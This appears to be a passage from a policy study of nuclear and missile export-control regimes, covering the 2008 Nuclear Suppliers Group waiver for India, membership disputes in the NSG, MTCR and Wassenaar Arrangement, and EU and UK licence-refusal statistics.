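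The Netherlands and Norway dropped their objections once the text mentioned Mukherjee's statement, and Switzerland followed by 1 a.m. When the meeting adjourned an hour later, Austria, China, Ireland, Japan and New Zealand had still not agreed. Japan gave way first, then China, then the other three, according to Varadarajan's *Inscrutable Chinese Behaviour at NSG Meet in Vienna* (2008). The members reached consensus at 11:56 a.m. on 6 September, and one diplomat told Reuters that "complete silence" followed.

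China's role is unclear. Diplomats from the six said it had quietly supported their proposals and hoped they would block the deal so that China would not have to. Others thought it was annoyed that the Americans had not consulted it. China also suggested wording that might have let "other states", meaning Pakistan, seek a similar exception. Nearly every member, including the six, rejected this. Bush reportedly called President Hu Jintao before China agreed. China's foreign minister later said he was shocked by reports that his country had obstructed the deal.

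Under the consensus rule, New Zealand could have blocked the decision as easily as the United States. One European diplomat said that his country and several others had been "leaned on at the highest levels", according to Varadarajan's *NSG waiver enables member states to provide India full civil nuclear cooperation* (2008). An Indian official described the tactic of separating the holdouts, none of whom "wanted to be the last man standing". Austria's government also faced an election on 28 September and had told the Americans it would prefer to decide afterwards, according to a cable released by WikiLeaks.

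In the Irish parliament a month later, Michael D. Higgins, then an opposition member, accused the government of giving up a veto that made Ireland the equal of 44 other members. The foreign minister replied that a large majority had favoured the exception, including several countries that usually agreed with Ireland. Brazil and South Africa, Ireland's partners in a coalition for nuclear disarmament, had strongly supported India, according to the Dáil Éireann record *International Agreements* (2008). Both men had a point. A small state can delay an NSG decision and improve its wording, but it faces serious consequences if it alone blocks what several large states want.

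### What the text says

The decision, published as *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)* (2008), has five numbered paragraphs. The first states general aims, such as preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, and notes India's energy needs.

The second lists steps that India had "voluntarily taken". India had decided to separate its civil nuclear plants from its military ones, negotiated a safeguards agreement for the civil plants and committed to an additional protocol for them. It was refraining from transferring enrichment and reprocessing technology to states that lacked it. It had set up national export controls, brought them into line with the NSG's lists and promised to adhere to the guidelines. Lastly, it was continuing its moratorium on nuclear testing, which no other item mentions, and was ready to work towards a treaty to end the production of nuclear material for weapons. India did not promise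 to stop producing that material in the meantime.

The exception, in the third paragraph, lets members sell India trigger-list and dual-use items for peaceful use in civil facilities under IAEA safeguards. All the other guidelines still apply, including the one on restraint in enrichment and reprocessing sales. At every plenary, members must tell one another which trigger-list transfers to India they have approved. They are invited but not required to share other information, such as their bilateral agreements. If any member thinks consultations are needed, all the members must meet and "then act in accordance with paragraph 16", under which they decide by consensus whether to end trade.

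Under the fourth paragraph, the chair consults India about changes to the guidelines and how to apply them. The fifth lets members ask the chair to send the text to the IAEA for publication.

The objectors therefore got a guarantee of a meeting after a nuclear test, but not that trade would end. They also did not get a ban on enrichment sales or a rule requiring India to return what it had bought. The final text differs from the American draft of 6 August on several other points.

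| Subject | Draft of 6 August | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| India's role | "A contributing partner in the non-proliferation regime" | No mention of partnership |
| India's commitments | Sales allowed "in view of" them | Sales "based on" them, as India repeated them on 5 September |
| Enrichment and reprocessing | Covered only by a general reference to the guidelines | The call for restraint named expressly |
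| Reporting of sales | None | Approved trigger-list transfers reported at each plenary |
| A member's concerns | Members consult through regular channels | Members must meet if one of them considers consultations necessary |
| Changes to the guidelines | Chair reviews them with all adherents; India's "participation" in the decisions | Chair consults India |

Changing "participation" to "consultations" removed what Kimball had called a veto for a non-member. Under the consensus rule, a state that took part in decisions might have been able to block them. The redrafting also removed a benefit for other outsiders. The August draft would have let every adherent comment on proposed amendments "on a non-discriminatory basis", but the final text gives that opportunity only to India. Few states would have noticed in 2008, when Israel was the only declared adherent. Jordan, Namibia and the United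 Arab Emirates have since declared adherence without receiving a comparable right.

### Two readings of a nuclear test

Immediately after the vote, several governments read out their understanding of what they had agreed. New Zealand said the exception would become "null and void" if India tested. Japan said the logical consequence would be to end trade. In a letter to parliament, published by the lower house (Tweede Kamer, 2008), the Dutch government said a breach of India's promises would be a reason for the Netherlands and most other members to stop cooperating. The letter also says the six had pressed for a reference to the treaty banning nuclear tests and the United States had resisted.

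None of these statements is part of the decision. The members put them in the NSG's internal records, which outsiders cannot read, although some governments published their own. The statements also contain assurances about enrichment. According to the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India*, Ireland said it understood that no member "currently intends" to transfer enrichment or reprocessing technology to India, wording that would let a government change its plans without breaking a promise.

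India read the text differently. On the day of the decision, Mukherjee called it a "clean waiver" in a statement released by the Embassy of India in Washington. The phrase "without prejudice to national positions", which appears beside the reference to India's commitments, reassured Indian officials. Argentina and Brazil had asked for the phrase to protect their own claim to enrichment technology, but the Indian officials thought it would help any supplier that wanted to keep selling after a nuclear test.

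Lewis (2008), in *India Gets NSG Waiver*, warned that India believed it had obtained protection against the consequences of a nuclear test, while NSG members believed they had obtained a political promise not to test, and that one side had to be wrong. The waiver's text does not settle the matter. Any one supplier could block a collective decision to end trade, but each member can stop its own sales without one, and American law would normally require the United States to do so. After a test, India would therefore probably lose some suppliers and keep others, and which ones it kept would depend on the reason for the test.

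### Who could read the drafts

The members negotiated in confidence, but the Arms Control Association published the American draft on 13 August, a week after it was submitted, and the revised draft on 3 September, the day before the second meeting. This gave critics a specific text to oppose. In mid-August, more than 150 experts and organisations from 24 countries wrote to the members' foreign ministers asking them to reject the proposal, according to the Arms Control Association's *Experts and Organizations from 24 Countries Call on Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2008).

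On 6 September the group announced that it had adopted a statement on India, but its *NSG Public Statement* (2008) did not describe the statement's contents. The final text was on the Arms Control Association's website by the next day. Germany sent it to the IAEA on 10 September, and the agency's corrected version is dated 19 September. The Dutch foreign minister gave members of parliament a copy on 7 October. In the meantime, one Indian newspaper printed the second draft as the final text, and India's foreign ministry had to correct the error.

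The terms of the India exception became public faster than the results of the London talks of the 1970s, which stayed secret for about two years. But outsiders could comment on the drafts only because somebody leaked them. Otherwise, the public would have learned the terms after the members had adopted the exception.

Pakistan had more at stake than any other outsider. It had no seat in the NSG, but it did sit on the IAEA's board, which had to approve India's safeguards agreement first. On 18 July it wrote to the members of both bodies, more than 60 states. The letter warned that India could divert some of its imported fuel to weapons and that the deal might speed up the arms race in South Asia. It also asked for the same terms for states such as Pakistan, as Varadarajan (2008) reported in *IAEA safeguards grant India nuclear weapons status*. This request conflicted with the warning, because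 if the model helped a state build bombs, extending it to Pakistan would make the arms race worse. But the request probably mattered more to Pakistan, whose main fear was an exception for India alone.

The American ambassador repeatedly pressed his Pakistani counterpart to withdraw the letter. The cable *IAEA/Board*, published by WikiLeaks, reports that Pakistan refused but said on 30 July that it would not call for a vote and would instead stress the "precedent" the agreement set. According to *Dawn*'s *Ex-envoy sheds light on mystery about failure to block IAEA India-specific deal*, Akram, a former Pakistani envoy, later said that the foreign ministry had changed its advice under pressure.

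Neither India nor Pakistan was an NSG member, but India had negotiated the draft before the members saw it, and it approved each change during the meeting. Pakistan could only write to the members and hope that one of them, probably China, would speak for it.

### The case for the exception

Supporters of the waiver argued that the old rule had stopped working. The NSG had introduced full-scope safeguards partly to persuade states such as India to give up nuclear weapons in exchange for technology. Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, said it had long been clear that India would not do this. The rule had therefore become a punishment rather than an inducement. The Irish foreign minister quoted Blix's argument in parliament to defend his reluctant vote.

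Srivastava added that asking India to join the NPT was futile, because India would join only as a nuclear-weapon state and the treaty could not admit it as one. The realistic choice was whether to leave India's civil nuclear industry mostly closed to inspectors or to open it. Six Indian power reactors were already under safeguards, and the deal would add eight, along with every future civilian reactor. Srivastava expected inspectors eventually to cover about 90% of India's nuclear facilities. India would also apply the NSG's export rules, which mattered because it could become a supplier itself.

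Energy was also part of the case for the exception. India's 1.1 billion people used about an eighth as much energy per head as the Japanese, according to the Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *On the Adoption of the “Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India”* (2008). Without more nuclear power, India would burn more coal, oil and gas.

### The case against it

Critics replied that the NSG had given India the NPT's main benefit, civilian nuclear trade, without the treaty's main obligation to give up nuclear weapons. Goff had told the Americans that other countries had given up nuclear programmes to join the treaty, so letting India trade without meeting the same conditions would be a double standard. Kimball (2008) called the decision "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions". India had not signed the test-ban treaty and was still producing material for bombs.

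Inspections of the 14 civil reactors could not limit India's arsenal, because India had chosen which reactors to leave out. Kimball objected more specifically that imported fuel might help the arsenal grow. India had little uranium of its own, so if it ran its civil reactors on foreign uranium, it could use more of its domestic supply for weapons. Safeguards would not detect this, since the imported fuel would stay in the civil reactors.

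The way the NSG reached its decision also hurt its credibility. In *Missed Opportunity*, Squassoni (2008) thought that some exception was inevitable once the United States, France and Russia wanted one, but that it could have had more conditions. In Squassoni's view, American pressure produced a quick decision rather than a good one, because Bush and Singh doubted that their successors would pursue the deal. Higgins asked how Ireland could now demand that Iran follow the rules.

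India, unlike Iran, had never broken the NPT, because it had never joined. A supporter of the exception could make this point, but it would do little to persuade a government that had joined. That government had accepted full-scope inspection and could now see India, which had refused it, buying the same reactors.

### Inspections, uranium and reactors since 2008

India kept its promise about inspections. Its safeguards agreement came into force in May 2009, and by the end of 2014 all 14 reactors were under safeguards, as planned. The additional protocol for its civil programme took effect in July 2014. India has not tested a nuclear weapon since 1998. It had its own reasons not to, but the waiver also gave it more trade to lose if it did.

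Suppliers soon signed nuclear cooperation agreements with India. Canada, whose reactor had produced the plutonium for India's 1974 test, signed in 2010 (Auner and Salisbury). Japan did not sign until 2016. The Japan Atomic Energy Commission (2010) had advised that Japan should cooperate only if India at least kept its 2008 commitments, and Japan's foreign minister had warned in New Delhi that Japan would suspend cooperation if India tested again. India has also bought uranium from Russia, Kazakhstan, Canada and others, which eased a shortage that had kept its reactors running below capacity.

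It is hard to establish whether these imports have helped India's weapons programme, as Kimball feared. They have certainly made it easier for India to set aside domestic uranium for weapons. But the eight excluded reactors and the weapons plants remain closed to inspectors, so outsiders cannot tell how much of that uranium India has used.

Reactor sales have disappointed most of the governments that wanted them. Before the waiver, Russia had provisionally agreed to build four more reactors in India, and France six. By the end of 2025, Russia had its four under construction at Kudankulam, but work had not begun on the French reactors or on any American one. Foreign companies objected to a 2010 Indian law that could make them pay for accidents. India's parliament replaced that law in December 2025, which may help them, but nuclear plants take so long to plan and build that the change would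 have had little effect on trade by 2026. The United States, which did most to obtain the exception, had therefore gained few nuclear sales from it after 17 years. Its larger motive was probably strategic, since Bush wanted closer ties with a rising Asian power.

The right to consultation has done less for India than its supporters may have hoped. In 2011 the NSG made NPT membership a condition for enrichment and reprocessing sales, which ruled India out. India's foreign secretary, Shivshankar Menon, had complained to Washington in February 2009 that such a ban would be a "derogation" from their bilateral agreement. India objected mostly in private and with little effect, according to *The Hindu*'s *NSG all set to up-end India's clean waiver*. In 2008 the United States had used the prospect of this ban to persuade the objectors not to insist on one in the waiver. The 2011 rule gave them part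 of what they had wanted, though it applied to every buyer.

At the NPT review conference of May 2010, non-aligned states criticised the preference given to a country outside the treaty. The final document again called for full-scope safeguards as a condition of new supply, a principle the parties had endorsed in 1995. But the conference had no power to reverse an NSG decision, so the exception remained, although most parties to the treaty had no part in making it.

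### China's reactors for Pakistan

Within two days of the waiver, a Japanese newspaper editorial predicted that China might offer Pakistan similar help (Hiroshima Peace Media Center, *Japan's misguided response to the U.S.-India nuclear pact*, 2008). In 2010 it became clear that China would build two more reactors at Chashma, in Pakistan's Punjab province, where it had already built one and was finishing another. The United States argued that the new reactors needed an NSG exception. China replied that the reactors fell under its cooperation with Pakistan from before China joined the group in 2004, and it did not ask for an exception.

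The two reactors started up in 2016 and 2017. China then built two much larger ones near Karachi, which entered service in 2021 and 2022, and work on another at Chashma began at the end of 2024. The IAEA inspects these reactors, but Pakistan, like India, has not accepted full-scope safeguards.

China would probably have gone on supplying Pakistan without the India waiver, since it had already used the argument about older agreements in 2004, four years before the waiver. The waiver did make its sales harder to oppose. A government that had just voted to let India buy reactors could still say that China was breaking the rules, but Pakistan could ask why the rules had changed only for India.

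India's exception also had a sounder basis than Pakistan's. Members debated India's case, attached commitments to it and published the result, while China relied on its own interpretation of an old agreement whose full terms outsiders have not seen. Pakistan has obtained reactors from China this way, but it still cannot buy them from the other members, and no NSG decision gives it a right to be consulted.

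## Who is admitted, and on what grounds

A state that joins a supplier group gets a vote on its rules, which outreach cannot provide. Brockmann and colleagues point out that an MTCR member also helps decide who else may join and sees the other members' intelligence on missile programmes. All three groups describe themselves as open to new members. When the Wassenaar Arrangement (2012) welcomed Mexico as its 41st member, it repeated that any state meeting the agreed criteria could join. The NSG describes itself as open to "further supplier countries" in a document the IAEA circulated in May 2026.

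Admissions have nevertheless almost stopped. Serbia was the last state to join the NSG, in April 2013. India was the last to join the MTCR, in June 2016, and Wassenaar, in December 2017.

### What the groups ask of an applicant

The NSG and Wassenaar publish lists of factors for judging an applicant. The MTCR has no formal list, but its website describes what members "tend to consider".

| | NSG | Wassenaar Arrangement | MTCR |
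|---|---|---|---|
| Role in trade | Can supply listed items, including items in transit | Produces or exports arms or industrial equipment | Not mentioned |
| Treaties | The NPT, a regional nuclear-weapon-free-zone treaty or an equivalent agreement; full-scope safeguards "as appropriate" | The NPT and the biological and chemical weapons conventions | None named |
| The group's own rules | Follows the guidelines | Uses the control lists as a reference for its own | Has controls that put the guidelines into effect |
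| Export controls | In force and based in law | Fully effective | Based in law and effectively enforced |
| Wider record | Supports efforts against weapons of mass destruction and their delivery vehicles | Follows the other groups' policies and lists | Shows a lasting commitment, and would strengthen non-proliferation by joining |

NSG members "should" consider their five factors "among others", so they may also weigh things not on the list. A World Trade Organization guide describes Wassenaar's factors the same way, but the Wassenaar Arrangement's website presents them as conditions that a state "must" meet.

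A state outside the NPT can still satisfy the NSG's treaty factor through one of five regional treaties, such as the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America. No such treaty covers South Asia, so India and Pakistan would have to rely on the factor's allowance for an "equivalent" agreement. Neither has signed one that most members would accept.

Under the consensus rule, any member can also block an applicant for reasons outside the listed criteria. In the MTCR, each government makes its own assessment and tells the others its position at the plenary. Brockmann and colleagues found that bilateral disputes and trade-offs over unrelated issues had clearly influenced some of these decisions.

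The procedure helps explain why an unsuccessful applicant gets no reasons. If one member withholds its consent, the application can stay on the agenda without being voted down. The group then has no decision to explain, and confidentiality means the objector need not explain its own. In every year-end statement from 2022 to 2025, the chair of the Wassenaar Arrangement reported in identical words that members had reviewed the progress of current applications, but no state joined in those years.

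### Critics who joined in the 1990s

Argentina, Brazil and South Africa had stayed out of the NPT and run nuclear programmes that inspectors could not fully see. South Africa had built six nuclear weapons. Argentina had also bought technology from several Western countries for its Condor II missile, and the discovery of those purchases was one reason the MTCR's members decided to expand the group in the early 1990s.

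Argentina, Brazil and South Africa all changed their nuclear policies before the NSG admitted them. South Africa dismantled its weapons and joined the NPT in 1991. Argentina and Brazil opened all their nuclear material to inspection under a joint agreement with the IAEA that took effect in March 1994. The NSG admitted Argentina the following month, South Africa in March 1995 and Brazil in April 1996. Argentina joined the NPT only in 1995 and Brazil only in 1998, but both already belonged to the Treaty of Tlatelolco. The criteria explain these admissions well, although American pressure had helped bring about the policy changes.

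Russia had been in the NSG from the start, as the Soviet Union, but was outside the MTCR. In 1992 the United States imposed sanctions on a Russian space company for selling rocket-engine technology to India. Russia cut back the sale in 1993 and agreed to follow the MTCR's guidelines, and the group admitted it in 1995. Its record of compliance was short, so its importance as a supplier probably counted for more. If Russia had stayed outside the group, it would have been an obvious alternative for buyers whom members refused.

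### China's two applications

China applied to both the NSG and the MTCR in 2004, but only the NSG admitted it. The NSG did so on 27 May, when it also admitted Estonia, Lithuania and Malta. China had joined the NPT in 1992 and introduced controls on nuclear dual-use exports in 1998. On the MTCR application, the United States cited weaknesses in China's controls on missile technology. Because the same government applied to both groups in the same year, the state of its controls in each field is a reasonable explanation for the different results.

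That explanation has weakened with time. China has been outside the MTCR for 22 years, and its relations with Washington have worsened greatly. China's missile controls may still be inadequate, but the MTCR has published no assessment that would let China or outsiders check.

China has never applied to Wassenaar. At a US Senate hearing in April 2000, William Reinsch, then the commerce official in charge of export controls, said that some members saw China as a market and wanted it to join, but that China was "not there yet" on non-proliferation and arms sales. A 2015 Saferworld study, cited by the *South China Morning Post*, found that Chinese policy elites thought an application unlikely while the MTCR kept China out. A diplomatic source told the newspaper that members might still disagree about China. The prospect of a veto seems to have been enough to keep China from applying.

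### Cyprus and the eight other EU states

Cyprus and Türkiye joined the NSG on the same day, 20 April 2000, so neither could use membership to block the other. Türkiye joined the MTCR in 1997 and has kept Cyprus out ever since. Cyprus is also the only EU state outside Wassenaar, probably because Türkiye, a founding member, has kept it out there too. Its exclusion from the two groups is almost entirely political, because Cyprus applies the same EU control list as states that all three groups have admitted.

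Eight other EU states are outside the MTCR: Croatia, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia. All eight belong to the NSG and Wassenaar, where Russia could also have blocked them. Russia's objection is therefore unlikely to be about the general quality of their export controls.

Russia did give a reason that sounds like a criterion when it told the other members in 2008 that the MTCR should admit countries with significant missile technology. It supported China and Kazakhstan. Malta would add little to a group of missile suppliers, but Luxembourg and Iceland do not build missiles either, and both have been members for decades and have helped to chair the group. Western members opposed both of Russia's preferred candidates. Each side was blocking states that the other wanted, and neither had much reason to give way first.

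### India's three admissions

India's first attempt to join the MTCR failed in October 2015, reportedly because Italy objected. The two countries were in a dispute over two Italian marines whom India had accused of killing two Indian fishermen in 2012. The second marine returned to Italy in May 2016, and the MTCR admitted India the next month. India's foreign ministry thanked every member for its support (Sputnik, 2016). India's missile exports had not changed in those eight months in any way that would explain the different outcome.

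Wassenaar then admitted India in December 2017, and the Australia Group did so in January 2018. Wassenaar's admission factors include adherence to the NPT, which India has never signed, so the members must have treated the treaty as one consideration among several. India chaired the Wassenaar plenary five years after joining.

China has no vote in any of these three groups, but it does have one in the NSG, and this is probably the main reason India is still outside. Another reason is that Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, which let India into the other groups, had doubts about admitting it to the NSG. The NPT matters more in the NSG because the group exists largely to carry out and extend the treaty's rules on nuclear trade.

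### India and Pakistan at the NSG

In November 2010, during a visit to New Delhi, President Barack Obama announced American support for India's membership of all four groups. The following May, the United States circulated a discussion paper to the other NSG members on how to admit India despite the treaty factor. The paper offered two options: rewriting the factors to describe India's situation, or recognising that an applicant did not have to meet every one of them.

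The wording of the factors supports the second option, since members need only consider them. The paper's weakness was that it fitted a rule to India's case. If India's conduct made up for its absence from the NPT, members would have to say what conduct was enough, and Pakistan could then ask to be judged by the same test.

India applied to join the NSG in May 2016, within days of declaring adherence to the group's guidelines, and Pakistan applied about a week later. India argued that NPT membership was not a precondition, because France had been in the NSG for years before it joined the treaty. China replied that France was a founder and had never had to apply. Pakistan asked the members to use the same criteria for both applicants.

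The members discussed the matter at their plenary in Seoul on 23 and 24 June. China insisted that applicants must belong to the NPT, and said the group should decide how to treat non-NPT states in general before it considered any one of them. According to press reports, several other governments, including Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, also wanted to agree on a process first. In their public statement, the members named neither applicant and said only that they had discussed the "technical, legal and political aspects" of admitting states outside the treaty and would continue to do so. India's foreign ministry blamed procedural obstacles raised by "one country", which was widely taken to mean China.

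After Seoul, the South Korean chair asked Rafael Grossi to look for a compromise. Grossi, an Argentine diplomat who now heads the IAEA, had been Nuclear Suppliers Group chair for the previous two years. In December 2016 he circulated a two-page draft with nine commitments for any applicant outside the NPT. The main ones were to:

- separate its present and future civil nuclear facilities from its military ones;
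- declare the civil facilities to the IAEA and put them under safeguards;
- bring an additional protocol for them into force;
- keep imported items out of uninspected facilities;
- refrain from nuclear tests, and explain how it would support the treaty banning them.

The draft also dealt with the risk that India, once inside, would keep Pakistan out. An applicant would agree to join any consensus the other members reached on the merits of a later application from a state outside the NPT. India could then not have been the only objector, but it could still have kept Pakistan out by getting one other government to object.

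Grossi's formula failed because governments objected to it for opposing reasons. India could argue that it had met most of the commitments since 2008. Pakistan, which had no additional protocol and no waiver, complained that the draft presented a description of India as general criteria. China still demanded a formula that treated all non-NPT states alike, followed by separate decisions on each country. Kimball objected instead that the commitments were too weak and required almost nothing new of India. He wanted members to demand steps towards disarmament, such as an end to producing material for bombs.

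A stricter formula might have satisfied Kimball and some of the smaller states, but India would probably have refused it. A looser one might have included Pakistan, which many members did not want. The A. Q. Khan network's sales also counted against Pakistan. Batool accepts in *Rebuilding nuclear credibility through fair energy access*, an article sympathetic to Pakistan's case, that this history still affects how some members see the country.

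The Nuclear Suppliers Group's (NSG) public statements of 2017, 2018 and 2019 reported further discussion of states outside the NPT. Its statement on the 2025 plenary does not mention the subject. The IAEA circular of May 2026 lists India and Pakistan as adherents. India was still seeking support in mid-2026, when its prime minister, Narendra Modi, visited Slovakia, an NSG member. The India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach for India Nuclear Suppliers Group membership* presents the resulting joint statement as an endorsement, but the sentence it quotes promises only a "constructive approach".

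According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023), India's and Pakistan's bids failed because neither country belongs to the NPT. This mostly explains Pakistan's failure. Its application would have struggled even without India's, though it helped China argue that India should not be admitted first. For India, China's opposition matters more. The other doubtful governments accepted the waiver in 2008 under American pressure, and they would probably have given way again if China had dropped its objection.

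Membership would also change less than either applicant's supporters suggest. India can already buy reactors and fuel under the 2008 waiver, so it would mainly gain a vote, which it lacked when the NSG restricted enrichment sales in 2011. Batool writes that Pakistan remains cut off from much of the nuclear market without membership. But as a member, Pakistan would still be subject to the full-scope safeguards condition, so it would need its own waiver before most suppliers could sell it a reactor.

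### What a new member adds and what it can block

The best argument for admission is how the states that joined in the 1990s have behaved since. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa have held every NSG chair since 2022, so former outsiders now explain and defend the guidelines to other outsiders. They have also influenced the guidelines. In 2011 the NSG made an additional protocol a condition for buying enrichment and reprocessing technology, but it accepted a regional inspection arrangement as an interim alternative. This suited Argentina and Brazil, which inspect each other's nuclear plants through a joint agency. Egypt objects to the same kind of condition but, as a non-member, cannot ask for an alternative from inside the group.

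Admitting more states also extends the controls to more of the world's suppliers. Of the 13 states that exported new missiles with a range above 280 km between 1987 and 2021, eight belong to the MTCR. The others appear to be China, Iran, Israel, Libya and North Korea. China is the only one of the five whose application the MTCR is known to have turned away, so accepting more applicants would close only part of the gap, though it could be an important part given how much China makes.

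Critics can fairly reply that admission placates the most influential governments and leaves the rules unchanged for everyone else. India's complaints about discriminatory controls faded as the groups admitted it. The NSG's first membership factor makes this pattern likely, because an applicant must be able to supply listed items or handle them in transit. A country that only wants to buy a research reactor would struggle to qualify, however good its record. Most non-members are neither suppliers nor shipping hubs, so admission cannot answer their complaint that they have no vote on the rules.

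For existing members, the drawback of admitting a state is that it gains a veto. China joined the NSG in 2004 and blocked India's entry 12 years later. Russia joined the MTCR in 1995 and has since kept out most of the EU's newer members. If India entered the NSG before Pakistan, Pakistan would have good reason to expect India to block its entry.

Members also worry that a larger group will decide more slowly. The NSG's history only partly supports this. France held up full-scope safeguards when the group had 15 members, but 27 members agreed on them in 1992. One determined opponent can block a group of any size, and each admission makes such an opponent more likely, especially if the new member is already in a dispute.

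### A process based on criteria

The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime* recommends judging MTCR applicants by agreed criteria, so that members cannot block them for unrelated political reasons. It also suggests majority or two-thirds votes on some decisions, and names China and Pakistan as possible members. Batool wants transparent, technical criteria for the NSG. Neither sets out a full procedure, but a workable one would probably need a public list of requirements, a written assessment of each applicant, and a rule that objectors must identify which requirement the applicant has not met.

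Such a process would help some applicants much more than others. Cyprus and the eight other EU states would have a strong claim to join the MTCR. China would learn which of its missile controls were inadequate and could decide whether to fix them. Namibia could be an early test for the NSG. It exports uranium, belongs to the NPT and has followed the guidelines since 2016. In August 2025 its cabinet decided to ask the NSG's chair and Grossi to support an application, according to the Windhoek Express' *Namibia to join Nuclear Suppliers Group*. The cabinet also authorised work on an independent nuclear regulator and on safeguards, so Namibia's national system may not be ready yet. Namibia would learn what was missing from a written assessment, whereas under the present procedure it may hear only that discussions continue.

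Criteria would do less for India and Pakistan. If the NSG made NPT membership compulsory, it would shut both out for as long as they kept their weapons. If it replaced the treaty with tests of conduct, members would have to agree on the tests, and Grossi's attempt shows that they would argue over each one according to which country it favoured. Members would have the political dispute when they wrote the criteria instead of when they judged the applicant. That would still be an improvement in one respect, because the criteria would be public and would apply to the next applicant too.

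Members have understandable reasons to resist admitting new states. A new member gains access to denial notices and intelligence. A government may distrust an applicant whose laws are in order but be unable to say why without revealing what it knows. Admitting the wrong state is also hard to undo, since under the consensus rule a member could presumably block its own expulsion. Russia kept its seat in all three groups after it invaded Ukraine.

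These reasons justify some discretion, but not Italy's reported objection to India over the marines or Türkiye's objection to Cyprus. A rule requiring members to give reasons for their objections could exempt intelligence and still bar objections based on such disputes. But members would have to adopt the rule by consensus, so Türkiye and Russia would need to agree to give up vetoes they are now using.

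## Do the controls withhold peaceful technology?

None of the supplier groups' published rules limits output, fixes prices or divides up customers, so judged by those rules the groups don't meet economists' definition of a cartel. In its description of itself, circulated by the IAEA in 2026, the NSG says it wants to "help sustain genuine commercial competition between suppliers", and its members do compete. Russian, French and American companies all pursued reactor contracts in India after the 2008 waiver.

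The NSG's rule on consulting a member that has already refused a sale reduces competition, but only for orders that at least one government has found suspicious. The rule comes closest to cartel behaviour, because members of a price-fixing cartel also need to know when one of them is secretly making extra sales. But a cartel member holds back sales to earn more on what it still sells, whereas a firm refused a licence earns nothing extra by losing the order. Another member may also still approve the sale.

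The economic charge is stronger for uranium enrichment. Four companies do almost all the world's commercial enrichment: one Russian, one Chinese, one French, and one jointly British, Dutch and German. All their home governments belong to the NSG. When the group tightened its conditions for selling enrichment technology in 2011, it also made entering the market harder for new competitors, because a country that cannot buy a plant has to keep buying enrichment from the existing companies. The danger of weapons justifies the rule, but the rule also benefits those companies.

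Members may also have an advantage as buyers. National licensing rules favour some countries, even though Reitmann is right that the NSG's guidelines do not favour members. An EU general licence, EU001, lets exporters send many dual-use goods to ten countries without applying for permission for each sale. It covered €8.6 billion of trade in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026).

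Membership of the supplier groups does not decide who is on that list. Liechtenstein is on it but does not belong to the NSG. South Korea belongs to all three groups but is not on it, so EU governments issued individual licences worth €2.6 billion for sales there. Most dual-use trade within the EU needs no licence, which benefits Cyprus even though Türkiye keeps it out of the MTCR. Preferential treatment seems to depend on political trust, which often goes with membership but does not require it.

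### How much suppliers refuse

Reitmann writes that the conflict China alleges between export controls and development is "easily disproved", because refusals made up only 0.03% of the EU's exports in 2020. The figure comes from the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2022). EU governments refused 559 exports that year, worth roughly €540 million. The Commission divided this by the EU's total exports to the rest of the world, about €1.7 trillion, most of which needed no licence. Refusals were 1.4% of the €38.4 billion of exports subject to dual-use controls.

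Counting decisions instead of euros gives a different refusal rate. Agence Europe's *Commission considers that investment screening and export controls play an important role* also reports 1.4%, from about 550 refusals and 40,000 applications. But the Commission's count of applications includes notices from exporters using general licences, which officials do not examine sale by sale. EU governments issued 19,412 individual licences in 2020, so if nearly all the refusals were of applications for individual licences, governments refused almost 3% of those applications. That rate is still low, but it is about 90 times the figure Reitmann uses.

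Later figures do not show a steady trend. Those for 2021 and 2022 come from the European Commission's *Report highlights EU's approach* (2025).

| Year | Refusals | Value refused | Share of all EU exports to the rest of the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 559 | About €0.54 billion (calculated) | 0.03% |
| 2021 | 568 | About €0.2 billion (calculated) | 0.01% |
| 2022 | 831 | €0.98 billion | 0.03% |
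| 2024 | 487 | €0.2 billion | 0.01% |

China, the country that complains most about controls, was the largest destination for the individual licences EU governments approved in 2024, with €9.6 billion, or 36% of the total value. The largest category of goods was nuclear materials, facilities and equipment, at €12.2 billion. These approvals are better evidence against a general policy of withholding technology than the 0.03% figure is.

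Britain refuses a larger share: in 2025 it refused 501 applications for standard licences out of 10,921 decisions, or about 5%, according to the Export Control Joint Unit's *Strategic export controls commentary* (2026). It refused an average of 304 a year from 2008 to 2024. These figures include weapons as well as dual-use goods, so they don't measure refusals of peaceful technology alone.

The United States approved 85% of nearly 38,000 export license applications in the 2023 fiscal year, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. The other 15% includes both refusals and applications that officials returned without a decision, for example because the paperwork was incomplete.

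### What the rates leave out

The refusal rate for any one buyer can differ greatly from the average. Most of Britain's 600 refusals in 2024 were for exports to China, according to Cooley's *UK Government Unveils 2024 Export Control Trends* (2025), a law firm's summary of the official data. Britain issued 622 standard licences for permanent exports to China in 2025. If the number was similar in 2024, Britain refused very roughly a third of the China applications it decided, compared with about 5% of applications overall.

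The main reason is that in May 2022 Britain added China to the countries covered by its military end-use controls, which can stop exports of unlisted goods meant for armed forces, police or intelligence services. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) did not require this, and China's membership of the group did not prevent it.

The same comparison is impossible for the EU because it publishes only total refusals, not the countries or goods concerned. The reporting guidelines that the Council of the European Union circulated in 2024 warn that a table showing approvals by both country and type of goods could reveal exporters' confidential business or help others undercut a restrictive decision. That is a reasonable concern about a detailed table, but a less convincing reason to withhold the number of refusals for each country.

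The NSG says that few parties to the NPT have been refused items on its lists, but it gives no number. If this is true, it largely answers the complaint that suppliers are breaking the treaty's promise of access.

Pakistan accuses suppliers of abusing catch-all controls, which let them block goods that are not on the control lists. These controls do account for many British refusals. The UK government's *United Kingdom Strategic Export Controls Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists reasons for refusing 508 licences, including a few for brokering. Officials cited the military catch-all in 194 cases, the catch-all for weapons of mass destruction in 34, and the risk that goods would reach the wrong user or serve the wrong purpose in 437. These numbers overlap because a refusal can have several reasons. A buyer who has studied the lists carefully can therefore still lose an order for something that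 is not on them, though the figures don't show whether officials judged those orders correctly.

An exporter can appeal if Britain refuses an export licence, but officials upheld the refusal in 87 of the 91 appeals they decided in 2025. The foreign buyer is not the applicant, so it relies on the exporter to decide that the sale is worth an appeal.

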